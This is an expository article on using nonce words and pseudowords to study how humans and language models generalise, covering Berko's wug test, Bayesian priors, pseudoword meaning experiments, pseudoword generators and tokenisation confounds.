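# Using Nonce Words to Study How Language Models Generalise to Unfamiliar Inputs

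## What nonce words are and why they are used to test generalisation

Nonce words are invented words with no established meaning. Researchers use them to study how people, and more recently language models, handle unfamiliar inputs. For example, an English speaker asked for the plural of the invented noun "wug" answers "wugs" without having heard "wugs" before or been told what a wug is.

A speaker who gives "dogs" as the plural of "dog" may simply be repeating a word they have heard thousands of times. If they give "wugs" as the plural of the invented word "wug", they cannot be repeating it, so they must be generalising, which means carrying something over from old cases to new ones. They might be using a rule ("add -s") or a comparison with "bugs" and "mugs". A correct answer on a real word is poor evidence of generalisation because recall would produce the same answer.

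The problem is worse with language models, whose training text may include trillions of words and may well contain the test items. For this reason, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) invented new words in four languages for *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*. "Wug" itself was no longer suitable because it has been in textbooks for decades. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses nonce words, so that recall of memorised text is not mistaken for a grasp of grammatical patterns. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, replaces real names with nonce names so that a model has to use the stated premises rather than its knowledge of the world.

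### Berko's 1958 study

In the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables ("kig", "naf", "sep") to measure how fast he forgot them, as Vitevitch (2025) recounts in *Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques*. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko used invented words to test whether young children have rules for building word forms or only remember forms they have heard. She argued that a child who says "witches" may have memorised the word, but a child who gives "gutches" as the plural of the invented word "gutch" must know something about English plurals.

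Berko first checked the 1,000 most frequent words in first-graders' vocabulary to see which endings children of that age already meet. She then made up words that follow the sound patterns of English and put them on 27 picture cards, along with a few real words. One card showed a bird-like animal and then two of them. The experimenter read, "This is a wug. Now there is another one ..." and the child supplied the missing word. Other cards tested past tenses, possessives, comparatives and words formed from other words, such as a name for a man whose job is to "zib".

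Nineteen preschoolers aged four to five and 61 first-graders aged five and a half to seven took the whole test. Another 14 preschoolers each took half of the inflection items in preliminary sessions. Twelve adults, all college graduates, answered the same items as the children, and their answers set the standard for what counted as correct.

| Form required | Real or invented word | Children who supplied it |
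|---|---|---|
| glasses | real | 91% |
| wugs | invented | 91% |
| tasses | invented | 36% |
| nizzes | invented | 28% |
| melted | real | 73% |
| binged (from "bing") | invented | 78% |
| motted | invented | 33% |
| rang | real | 17% |

The gap between "glasses" and "tasses" is probably the best argument for testing with nonce words. On a test with real words, nearly all the children would have appeared to know the "-es" plural. Most of them knew the word "glasses" but could not extend its ending to a new noun that rhymes with "glass". Being a year or two older made little difference to this. Correct answers for "glasses" rose from 75% among preschoolers to 99% among first-graders, while those for "tasses" rose from 28% to 39%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

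Wrong answers also followed a pattern. Children who missed "tasses" mostly repeated the word unchanged, and 62% said "one tass, two tass" with some conviction. Berko concluded that they were following a simpler rule than adults do, adding an "s" or "z" sound unless the word already ended in a hissing or buzzing sound, in which case they treated it as plural.

Adults and children also differed on the invented verb "gling". Three quarters of the adults gave "glang" or "glung" as its past tense, following the pattern of "rang" and "clung". Almost no child did, and few of the children could produce even "rang". The same nonce word drew different answers from people with different experience of English, so it is useful for testing what a learner has picked up.

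### How an unfamiliar word reaches a language model

In these experiments, a nonce word is a word invented for a test, with no established meaning. A *pseudoword* is a nonce word that follows the spelling and sound patterns of a language. "Wug" is a pseudoword of English, but "xqzt" is not. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pseudowords as probes* that readers have no stored knowledge of a pseudoword and must rely only on its form. The form can still suggest a meaning, for example when a string ends like a familiar word or starts with "gl-", as "glitter" and "glow" do.

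Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into *tokens*, strings of characters that the model treats as single units. The tokeniser chooses the cuts largely by how often strings occur in text. It usually keeps frequent words whole but splits nonce words, so the model typically receives a nonce word as familiar tokens in an unfamiliar sequence. Chen and colleagues give examples from the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It keeps "glass" whole but splits the Italian pseudoword "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which happens to be a real Italian diminutive ending. It splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which means much to an Italian speaker.

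The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the answer is complete. The model learns to compute these probabilities in *pretraining*, when a learning algorithm adjusts its weights on a very large body of text to make the actual next token more probable. *Post-training* then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards.

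A model's *training distribution* is the range of inputs it learned from, with their frequencies. An *out-of-distribution input* differs from those inputs in some respect, which has to be stated because hardly any input is new in every way. For example, "There are two wugs" contains a noun that is rare or absent in the training text, but its sentence frame is extremely common there. A model may do well with the sentence because of the familiar frame, in which case its success doesn't show that it can handle novelty in general.

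### Inductive bias, priors and Bayes' rule

A finite set of examples never determines how a learner should generalise from it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a learner who hears that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and must guess which other strings are. One learner might think of the number line and propose "3,4 -> 5". Another might assume that valid strings share characters with the example and propose "3,4 -> 3". Both guesses fit the evidence. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit equally well. Bias in this sense is not a fault, since a learner without any could not generalise at all.

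A *prior* is an inductive bias written as a probability distribution over hypotheses before the learner sees the evidence at hand. Bayes' rule gives the way to update it. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is proportional to its probability before the evidence, multiplied by how probable the hypothesis makes that evidence. In symbols, with *h* for a hypothesis and *d* for the evidence:

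P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, P(d | h) is the likelihood, and P(h | d) is the posterior. P(d) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

Take a listener who entertains two hypotheses about "wug". Either its plural is "wugs", or the word stays the same in the plural, like "sheep". Most English nouns take "-s", so suppose the listener gives the regular plural a prior of 0.9 and the unchanged plural 0.1. With no evidence, those numbers stand. Now somebody says "I saw a wug". A singular is equally probable on both hypotheses, say 0.2, and the posterior for the regular plural is

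(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.9

The 0.2 cancels, as any other shared value would. Evidence that fits both hypotheses equally well doesn't change how likely the listener thinks each one is, so a listener who has to answer will say "wugs" based on the prior alone.

A single sentence can overturn a strong prior if it is much more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Suppose the listener hears "three wug were grazing", which has a likelihood of 0.5 if the plural is unchanged and 0.01 (a slip of the tongue) if it is regular. The probability of the regular plural falls from 0.9 to 0.009 / 0.059, or about 0.15. If the prior for the unchanged plural had been zero, no sentence could have raised it, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

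In psychology, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) used this scheme in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* to explain how adults and children can infer a sensible meaning for a new word from one or a few examples. The scheme fits neural networks more loosely, but the distinction between a low prior and a zero prior is still useful. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators in a debate about language models and linguistics, likens the biases of large networks to soft Bayesian priors more than to hard limits on what they can learn.

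### Where a model's biases come from

A bias in a finished assistant can come from its architecture and learning algorithm, from regularities it learned in pretraining, or from habits added in post-training. A single response to a nonce word does not show which source is responsible, so researchers have needed controlled training experiments to separate them.

Architecture matters even before a model has learned any particular language. In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design, on altered natural text and artificial languages. Both had more trouble with languages in which the preceding few symbols give little help in predicting the next one. Design choices can matter most when examples are few. *Character-aware Transformers Learn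 an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares five small models on an irregular verb pattern. The three that encoded grammatical tags without regard to their position did better when the training data held few irregular verbs. When 90% of the verbs followed the irregular pattern, all five models reached between 81% and 83% accuracy. Overall, the frequency of a verb class in training mattered more than the design.

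That suggests pretraining is the larger influence. Griffiths and colleagues go further, arguing that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from one trained from scratch. In Bayesian terms, what a model learned from its pretraining data acts as the prior for the next prompt.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared how much pretraining and post-training affect a model's cognitive biases. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. They then scored the resulting models on 32 biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, and random seeds made only a small difference. The experiment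 does not separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture, because OLMo and T5 differ in both.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, attribute more of the bias to post-training. They gave successive versions of one open model, Olmo-3-7B, 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, 30 times each, and counted a request as biased if one answer made up more than 65% of the samples. The share of biased requests was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after training on preferences between answers, and 51.5% after training with automatically checked rewards.

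Most of that growth was in biases that did not survive rewording. Vo and colleagues tested this by also placing each request in 30 everyday scenarios. After training on example answers, the model named the monarch every time it was asked directly for a random popular butterfly, and in 93% of the scenarios. It chose 42 as a random number 73% of the time when asked directly, but only 13% of the time in the scenarios. Over all of post-training, biases that survived rewording grew only from 9.8% to 12.6% of requests, while those that did not grew from 8.0% to 38.9%. Some of the first jump could also be due to the format, because the pretrained model needed a bare question-and-answer template.

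Neither experiment used nonce words, so applying their results here is an extrapolation. Still, they give good reason to be cautious about testing an assistant with one question in one wording. The answer may reflect a habit, acquired late in training, of committing to a single reply, and may show little about what the model learned from text.

### Two questions for nonce-word probes

The "wug" example suggests that such probes can reveal a model's priors, because an answer given without evidence should reflect only the prior. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried a pure version of this in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They gave small models random strings of letters, presented as coded messages, and asked how many places in the alphabet the code had shifted each letter. No answer was better than any other, but the models still showed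 clear preferences. Cheng and colleagues treat the distribution they recovered as a summary of behaviour, not as an object stored inside the model, which limits how much any probe of this kind can establish.

Nonce words also raise the question of when a model should decline to answer. Berko remarked that a child who had merely memorised words might be expected to refuse to give the plural of "wug", because nobody had ever told the child what it was. In her study, a refusal would have been a sign of missing knowledge. But while a model can work out "wugs" from English grammar, it has no basis for defining "wug" or dating its discovery, so any answer it gave to those questions would be invented.

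Refusing to define any strange-looking word would also be a bad policy, because some are real. In June 2024 Vitevitch asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to define 52 obsolete English words that few living speakers would know. It defined 36 correctly, replied that 11 were not recognised words, and gave wrong definitions for five. For example, it defined "flothery", which once meant slovenly but trying to be showy, as "light, airy, or fluffy", akin to froth.

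## How people interpret words they have never seen

ChatGPT's wrong definition of "flothery" looks like a guess from the word's form, and people make the same kind of guess. *Meaning Beyond Lexicality* (de Varda, Gatti and colleagues, 2024) studied people's definitions of pseudowords. One person defined "kittings" as "small feline animals born in a barn", while another thought they were ropes for holding down a balloon.

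Words with similar forms tend to be slightly more similar in meaning than chance would predict, and a reader who has picked up such regularities could apply them to a new word. Psychologists traditionally treated pseudowords as having a valid form but no meaning, which made them useful control items in reading experiments. This fits Ferdinand de Saussure's idea, set out in 1916, that only convention links a word's form to its meaning. If so, a reader who doesn't know the convention could only guess at random. Researchers now, however, collect ratings of the emotional tone of pseudowords. *When the meaningless make sense* (Martínez-Tomás, Guasch and colleagues, 2026) reports such ratings for 4,800 Spanish pseudowords.

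### Lexical decision and fastText

In a *lexical decision* task, participants see a string of letters on a screen and press one key if it is a word and another if it isn't. The experimenter records the answer and the response time. The task includes pseudowords so that participants have something to reject. People usually respond faster to words than to pseudowords, and *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* found this again. If pseudowords were meaningless, two that looked equally like real words should take equally long to reject.

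To test that, researchers need to estimate what a pseudoword might suggest to a reader. Many use *fastText*, a model that represents a string by combining vectors for its overlapping character sequences. Each vector is a list of numbers, 300 in the Italian version of the model. fastText learns its vectors by predicting words from the words around them, so strings that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

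fastText represents a word from its training data by combining a vector for the whole word with vectors for the five-character sequences inside it. A pseudoword has no whole-word vector, so fastText uses only the sequence vectors. Gatti, Petilli and colleagues (2025), in *False memories from nowhere*, give the example of "boppies". With "<" and ">" marking the start and end of the string, its sequences are "<bopp", "boppi", "oppie", "ppies" and "pies>". Although "boppies" was not in the training data, these sequences appeared there inside other words.

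Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that each vector had two numbers instead of 300, and that the five sequences had the made-up vectors (1, 2), (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0). Their average, (2, 1), is the vector for "boppies". To compare it with the vector of a real word, researchers compute the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. If "toys" had the vector (1, 2), its cosine with "boppies" would be (2×1 + 1×2) / (√5 × √5) = 4/5, or 0.8. If "taxes" had (−1, 2), the cosine would be 0. fastText would then predict that people find "boppies" closer in meaning to "toys". (Some versions add the vectors up without averaging, which changes the length of the result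 but not the cosine.)

The method requires pseudowords that look like real words, because fastText gives an effectively random vector to any letter sequence that never occurred in training. It is therefore of little use for a string like "klvmst".

With these estimates, the older view's prediction turns out to be wrong. Hendrix and Sun (2021) found that people took longer to reject a pseudoword when its vector lay close to those of its five nearest words, a study cited in *On humans' (explicit) intuitions about the meaning of novel words* (Gatti, Rodio and colleagues, 2024).

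### Priming and false memories

A *semantic priming* task adds a step to lexical decision by showing participants a word, called the prime, before the string they have to judge. With real words, a related prime speeds up the answer, so people recognise "doctor" faster after "nurse" than after "table". *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* confirmed the effect and found that it varied between languages.

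Gatti, Marelli and Rinaldi (2023), in *Out-of-vocabulary but not meaningless*, reanalysed the largest behavioural database on semantic priming and then ran a new experiment in Italian that controlled for possible confounds. In both, people were slower and less accurate at rejecting a pseudoword the more closely its vector was related to the prime's. A likely reason is that the right answer is "not a word", and a feeling that the string fits with the prime makes people more inclined to answer "word". This implies that people find some meaning in pseudowords, since a meaningless string could not fit one prime better than another.

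Similar effects appear in memory. In *False memories from nowhere*, Gatti and colleagues had 63 Italian speakers memorise 15 lists of 12 pseudowords each. After each list, participants did a two-minute distracting task and were then tested on 12 items, eight of them new. They wrongly recognised 20% of the new pseudowords whose vectors were closest to the list's average vector, compared with 9% of those farthest away. Similar spelling explained more of these errors than similar vectors did, but adding the vectors to a statistical model that already included spelling improved its predictions of the errors.

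Response times and memory errors are indirect evidence, though. Somebody may be slow to reject "boppies" without having any idea what it could mean.

### Choosing between two options

In a *forced choice* task, people give their judgement directly. Gatti and colleagues (2024) ran two such experiments in Italian, each with 60 native speakers and 50 items. They used fastText to pick the items, so the model's predictions were recorded before anyone saw the items.

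In the first experiment, participants saw a real word and two pseudowords, such as "zuffa" (a scuffle) with "umalo" and "tallarni", and chose the pseudoword closer to it in meaning. One option had a cosine similarity of 0.20 to 0.44 with the word, and the other had 0.05 or less. In the second experiment, participants saw a pseudoword, such as "troganerio", and chose which of two real words, such as "plotone" (platoon) and "assessore" (a local government official), was closer to it in meaning. Participants read in the instructions that an unfamiliar string could still evoke a meaning, and they had no time limit.

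Chen and colleagues, who later gave the same items to language models, report that people agreed with fastText 66.3% of the time in the first experiment and 58.1% in the second, where chance is 50%. The original analysis gave these effects as log-odds of 0.68 and 0.33, where chance is 0, which means people sided with fastText about twice as often as against it in the first experiment and about 1.4 times as often in the second. People also agreed with fastText more on items where the two options differed more in cosine. The evidence for this last result is weaker, because the p-values were .04 and .03 and the researchers had not preregistered the study.

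To make it less likely that people were using something simpler than the contexts in which letter sequences typically appear, Gatti and colleagues balanced the options for length and for similarity of spelling to the target, and avoided rhymes, shared first letters and recognisable suffixes. They also checked two other explanations.

One possible explanation is that certain sounds suggest the same things to speakers of any language, as in the bouba/kiki effect, where people match "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a spiky one. If so, vectors learned from Finnish or Basque text should also predict the Italians' choices. The Finnish and Basque models agreed with those choices 50% and 53% of the time in the first experiment and 55% and 52% in the second, and none of these figures differed reliably from chance. This is fairly convincing evidence against the explanation in the first experiment,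 but the second is less clear because the 55% for Finnish is not far below the 58% for Italian.

People may instead think of real words with similar spellings and borrow their meanings. Gatti and colleagues tested this by giving each pseudoword the average vector of its five closest neighbours in spelling. These averages predicted 60% of choices in the first experiment, which is better than chance but worse than fastText. In the second experiment they predicted 53%, which is not reliably better than chance. Resemblance to whole words may therefore account for part of the first result.

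### Writing definitions

A faint preference is enough to choose between two options, but in a *free definition* task people have to write down what the word might mean. These answers are difficult to score. De Varda and colleagues used language models to turn both the pseudowords and the definitions into vectors. If people were guessing at random, definitions of "visk" would be no closer on average to "visk" than to any other pseudoword.

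Their first, exploratory study reused 5,640 definitions of 499 pseudowords, collected from 112 people for an experiment on whether pseudowords seem positive or negative. The researchers deleted the pseudoword from each definition and discarded definitions that still shared a token with it, because the overlap would have inflated their similarity. They ran 18 language models, including several versions of GPT-2 and BERT, and represented each definition by the average of its words' vectors. With 17 of the 18 models, definitions were significantly closer to their own pseudowords than to the others. The effect was strongest with the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

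The second study was preregistered and used that model alone. Two hundred English speakers in the United States each defined 20 pseudowords and 20 very familiar words, giving ten definitions for each of 400 pseudowords and 400 words. On average, a definition's cosine similarity to its own pseudoword was 0.0082 higher than its similarity to the others (t = 25.0). For real words the difference was 0.0527 (t = 122.3), more than six times as large. The high t-value for pseudowords means the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. De Varda and colleagues also ranked all 400 items by their closeness to each definition and counted how often the right one came near the top.

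| Rank of the item that the person was defining | Chance | Pseudowords | Real words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest of 400 | 0.25% | 0.55% | 5.60% |
| Among the closest 10 | 2.5% | 4.07% | 21.67% |
| Among the closest 20 | 5% | 7.76% | 30.63% |

Everyone in the study knew the real words, but the right one still came first for under 6% of definitions. The vectors must therefore miss much of a definition's meaning, which partly explains the low figures for pseudowords.

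The language model and the people might also share some quirk that makes the definitions look more systematic than they are. A further analysis avoided this problem by leaving out the pseudowords' vectors and comparing the definitions only with each other. Definitions of the same pseudoword were more alike than definitions of different pseudowords (t = 20.0).

It is less clear which cues people use. Longer pseudowords got definitions closer to their vectors, perhaps because they offer more letters to work with. So did pseudowords containing the token "s". De Varda and colleagues suspect that people read the "s" as a plural ending and described several things. If so, some of the effect comes from grammar and is little evidence of richer meanings. Leaving out the four pseudowords that contained recognisable words, such as "punstack", made almost no difference.

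These findings show that pseudowords carry some meaning for readers. But the tendencies are weak and show up over hundreds or thousands of responses, so they don't show that each pseudoword has a meaning most people would recognise. For example, one person defined "visk" as a container for liquids and another as a disease in which your legs fall off. "Skeb" was a Viking weapon to one person and a small bug to another.

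### Why human answers are a baseline and not an answer key

Chen and colleagues measured disagreement in the two Italian forced-choice experiments by computing the entropy of the responses to each item. Entropy is 0 bits if everyone picks the same option and 1 bit if people split evenly. The mean was about 0.87 bits in both experiments, equivalent to a split of roughly 71 to 29. A few items came close to consensus, with the most lopsided split at about 95 to 5.

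These splits were largely consistent between groups of participants. Chen and colleagues repeatedly divided the participants into two random halves, and items that leaned one way in one half tended to lean the same way in the other, with median correlations of 0.85 and 0.90. An item can therefore have a stable tendency even when many individuals go against it.

This limits how well any model can do. A model that always picked the more popular option would agree with individual people only about 70% of the time. fastText came close to that limit in the first experiment, at 66.3%, but fell well short in the second, at 58.1%, so people must share some preferences in the second experiment that fastText does not capture.

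A model that picks the less popular option has not made a mistake. No convention determines whether "umalo" or "tallarni" is more like a scuffle, whereas Berko could treat adults' answers as correct because English has a settled way of forming most plurals. People's preferences also depend on what they have read and heard. The participants in the Italian experiments were native speakers aged 19 to 35, and vectors from Finnish and Basque text did not reliably predict their choices. A language model trained mostly on English could reasonably give different answers.

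Human data are still needed for comparison. They show that a learner can pick up a signal in the items, so if a model's choices agree with people's no more often than chance, the items are not the cause. They also show how much agreement to expect, which is far below 100% for these items.

The tasks also didn't allow people to decline to guess, a response that matters for language models. The forced-choice experiments had no "neither" option, and De Varda and colleagues excluded 30 people who had often ignored the instructions, for example by writing "I don't know". The data therefore describe what people guess when they have to. We can't use them to estimate how often someone who came across "visk" in a book would say they didn't know the word, or to call a model less human because it declines to define it.

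## Making nonce inputs for language models and reading the responses

A nonce-word experiment only works if the words are new to the person or model responding. The oldest way to make a pseudoword is to change a letter or two of a real word, such as turning "clean" into "cleam". *UniPseudo* (New, Bourgin and colleagues, 2023) notes that this works badly for long words, because readers can still recognise "abdomen" in "addomen" and may respond to the real word instead. Psychologists have therefore written programs that build pseudowords from smaller parts, and researchers who test language models often use these programs too.

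### Wuggy, Markov generators and blends

The pseudowords in the Italian forced-choice experiments came from Wuggy, a program that Keuleers and Brysbaert (2010) introduced in a paper of the same name. It starts from a list of real words divided into syllables and splits each syllable into the consonants before the vowel, the vowel, and the consonants after it. The user supplies a real word as a template, and Wuggy recombines parts into new strings, searching for ones whose parts follow each other about as often as the template's parts do. If it finds none, it gradually allows larger differences in frequency.

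We can follow Wuggy's method by hand with "blanket". Its syllables, "blan" and "ket", split into six parts: "bl", "a", "n", "k", "e" and "t". Wuggy's default settings keep two thirds of the parts and preserve the length, so four parts stay and two change. Replacing "bl" with "dr" and "n" with "s" gives "drasket". The new sequences occur in English words: "dr" comes before "a" in "dragon", and "ask" runs across the syllable boundary in "basket". (Wuggy would use counts from its word list instead of single examples.) But replacing "bl" with "tr" and "a" with "i" gives "trinket", so we still need to check that the output isn't a real word.

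UniPseudo, the program by New and colleagues, builds pseudowords from overlapping groups of letters, usually three letters long. It is a Markov generator, meaning that each step depends only on the last few letters. To make a six-letter French pseudoword, it might start with "ten" from "tennis". The next group must begin with "en" and come from the second position in some word, like "ens" in "pensée". Adding "nsu" from "consul" and "sus" from "dessus" completes "tensus". The user supplies the source words, so a list of verbs produces pseudowords that look like verbs. The *DERELAB* benchmark uses a similar generator, which distinguishes only the beginning, middle and end of a word.

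The most word-like pseudowords are not always the best ones for this purpose. New and colleagues tested three generators with an algorithm that classifies strings as words or nonwords by comparing them with strings it has already processed. On eight-letter French dictionary forms, the algorithm could distinguish Wuggy's pseudowords from real words, but not UniPseudo's. However, in a related sample of 100 pseudowords from each program, 32 of UniPseudo's were one letter away from a real word, compared with 6 of Wuggy's. UniPseudo's published examples of English "pseudoverbs" include the real words "yelped" and "railed". New and colleagues recommend generating about three times as many items as needed and selecting by hand.

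Researchers can also blend real words, as Lewis Carroll did in his poem "Jabberwocky" (1871), where "slithy" combines "lithe" and "slimy". Blends are useful for testing whether a model can work out a meaning from recognisable parts, but unsuitable if the word should not suggest any meaning. Generators sometimes produce recognisable parts by accident. One of DERELAB's example names is "Atool", which contains "tool", one of the benchmark's categories.

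### Checking that a word does not exist

A common first check is *edit distance* (or Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. "Drasket" is two edits from "basket" (delete the "d" and change "r" to "b") and two from "brisket". In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) discarded any Wuggy output that was within one edit of a dictionary word, shared a stem with one, or sounded like one. The last rule is needed for strings like "throan", which is two edits from "throne" but sounds the same.

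Passing such a filter doesn't guarantee that people will find a word unfamiliar. In *Constructing Pseudowords with Constraints on Morphological Features*, a study of Polish, Dołżycka, Nikadon and Formanowicz (2022) measured each item's average edit distance to its 20 nearest real words and asked about 590 people in two surveys how much the items resembled real words. Of the four correlations between distance and rated resemblance, only one was statistically significant, and it was weak (−0.31). This may partly be because the items they kept had similar distances, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Still, the result is a good reason to have people look at the items.

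The next check is to search a large body of text for the exact string and keep only items with no matches. A word with no matches may still exist elsewhere. Haslett and Cai (2025) note in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?* that roughly half of the different words in any dataset occur in it only once, so a different sample of text would miss many of those words and contain others. The string could also be a surname, a username, a brand or a misspelling. Researchers usually cannot search the training data of commercial models.

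A pseudoword can also resemble a real word in another language, which matters because one model typically handles many languages. The Italian pseudoword "mesetta" is one letter away from "meseta", Spanish for a plateau. A check against an Italian dictionary would not find this resemblance, but a model trained on Spanish text could well respond to it.

How much it matters if a nonce word turns out to exist depends on what is being tested. "Draskets" is still a reasonable test of English plurals even if someone has the surname Drasket. But in a benchmark such as PhantomBench, which tests whether models invent facts about non-existent things, a correct answer could look like an invention if the item turned out to exist.

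### Tokenisation

A new word is still built from existing tokens, and this is probably the most important confound in nonce-word tests of language models. A language model's tokens do not overlap, unlike fastText's letter sequences, so the model sees each word divided in only one way. GPT-4o receives "mesetta" as two tokens, one of them the Italian ending "etta", and "silargloipe" as four that suggest very little. If it responds differently to the two words, the cause could be the number of tokens, what they suggest, or the spelling itself.

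Tokenisers can also split similarly spelled words very differently. Chen and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o's tokeniser, which divides "glitter" into "gl" and "itter" but "glisten" into "g" and "listen". The "gl-" that might suggest shining to a human reader is a single token only in "glitter". Capitals and spaces also affect tokenisation. GPT-4's tokeniser divides "encodings" into two tokens but "ENCODINGS" into three, and it usually attaches the preceding space to the first token of a word.

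Tokens carry some meaning. Haslett and Cai compared pairs of real words in 41 languages, using the tokenisers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Some pairs shared a token, like "baton" and "bathe". Others shared a string of similar length that was not necessarily a token, like "baton" and "glutton", and the rest were random, like "baton" and "dog". Pairs that shared a token were closer in meaning on average than the other two kinds, as measured by the contexts in which the words occur. A model could therefore learn something useful about an unfamiliar word from its tokens.

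But Haslett (2025) found in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* that tokens can also mislead a model. Many Chinese characters contain a component, called a semantic radical, that hints at their meaning. To separate the influence of radicals from that of tokens, Haslett paired characters that shared a radical, a first token, both or neither. The characters for "camel" and "tailbone" have the same first token in GPT-4o but different radicals. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 rated the similarity of such pairs and picked the odd one out from sets of five characters. In both tasks, mismatches between tokens and radicals systematically distorted the answers. Mismatches between tokens and word endings had the same effect in 12 European languages. For example, models tended to treat the French "entrons" as unlike "portons" and "sortons", because its ending "-ons" is part of the token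 "rons".

These experiments used real characters and words, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be for nonce words. It could be larger, because the model has no stored word to fall back on. But Haslett cites evidence that models can partly infer the letters inside a token, and that their early layers combine tokens into something like whole words. It makes sense to run every item through each model's tokeniser, exactly as it will appear in the prompt, and to match the conditions for the number and kind of tokens.

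### A comparison of tags and wug-like words

Researchers who train their own models can avoid familiar tokens by adding a new one to the vocabulary. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* They inserted sentences containing invented words into 675,000 sentences from Wikipedia and trained small models on the result. Each invented word was a numbered tag that the tokeniser treated as a single token. They then tested whether the models scored the grammatical sentence in each pair higher than the ungrammatical one, so chance accuracy was 50%.

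For three kinds of agreement, they repeated the test with pseudowords from Wuggy instead of the tags. Unlike the tags, the Wuggy words had a plural ending where the grammar called for one. A third version added the endings to the tags, to separate the effect of the endings from that of familiar tokens. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the models judged correctly. The ranges cover three different sets of 200 Wuggy words.

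| Invented word | Times inserted in training | "themselves" or "itself" | "this" or "these" | "is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tag | 0 | 57.5 | 47.0 | 62.2 |
| Tag with endings | 0 | 59.0 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Wuggy word | 0 | 81.2–81.5 | 88.7–91.2 | 85.0–86.7 |
| Plain tag | 25 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| Tag with endings | 25 | 94.0 | 99.5 | 91.3 |
| Wuggy word | 25 | 90.5–92.3 | 87.5–87.7 | 86.5–90.2 |

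With no training sentences, replacing the plain tags with Wuggy words raised the "this"/"these" score from below chance to about 90%. Most of this gain seems to come from the plural "s", because just adding endings to the tags raised the score to 80.5%. The endings made almost no difference to the "themselves"/"itself" score, but the familiar tokens in the Wuggy words seem to have helped more there. After 25 insertions, the tags with endings did best in all three columns. A researcher could therefore draw different conclusions about what a model knows from the same grammatical test, depending on how the words were made.

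Oba and colleagues preferred the plain tags because they wanted to control exactly how much evidence the model had about each word. These tags have two drawbacks. The model represents a tag absent from its training data with random numbers, so the tag's score is partly noise, and the tag is very unlike any word a person would meet. Other researchers skip spelling and sample nonce items as embedding vectors. Anyone testing a finished assistant through its normal interface has to use ordinary strings and account for how they are split into tokens.

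### What different readouts measure

One way to read a model's response is to compare the probabilities it gives to alternatives. The log-probability of a string *s* is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

log P(s) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Total log-probability favours strings with few tokens, because each extra token usually lowers the total. Dividing by the number of tokens can instead favour strings with many. Suppose one option has two tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5, and another has four with probabilities 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The first is more probable overall (0.1 against about 0.073), but the second scores higher after division, with an average log-probability of −0.65 against −1.15. The high later probabilities may mean only that the model can easily complete the string once it has started.

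Oba and colleagues divided sentence scores by length and acknowledged that some bias could remain. A safer design keeps the nonce word the same in both sentences and changes only a familiar single-token word, such as "this" or "these". Many commercial assistants do not reveal sentence probabilities, however, and the more probable string is not necessarily what an assistant would say when asked.

Prompted choice works with any assistant, but some replies will be unusable. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the Italian model Minerva sometimes gave no answer or named more than one option. After they excluded those replies, Minerva's agreement with people on the first experiment was 58.8%, significantly above chance (p = .018). On the 35 items that all five models had answered validly, agreement was 57.2%, which was no longer significant (p = .052). Researchers should report how many replies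 they excluded and check whether the result depends on them.

Free-text questions show what the model would say without a list of options, and they let it answer "I don't know that word". But "What does 'drasket' mean?" implies that the word has a meaning, so the model may give a definition partly because of how the question is worded. A person or another model also has to score the answers.

Embeddings, the vectors inside a model, provide a measure that doesn't depend on whether the model answers. Haslett and Cai warn that the obvious method, averaging the vectors of a word's tokens, is circular because words that share a token automatically look similar. Averaging can also bring in meanings from the wrong language. For example, GPT-4 receives the French "lapin" (rabbit) as "lap" and "in", so the average would reflect the English meaning of "lap" more than the meaning of "lapin".

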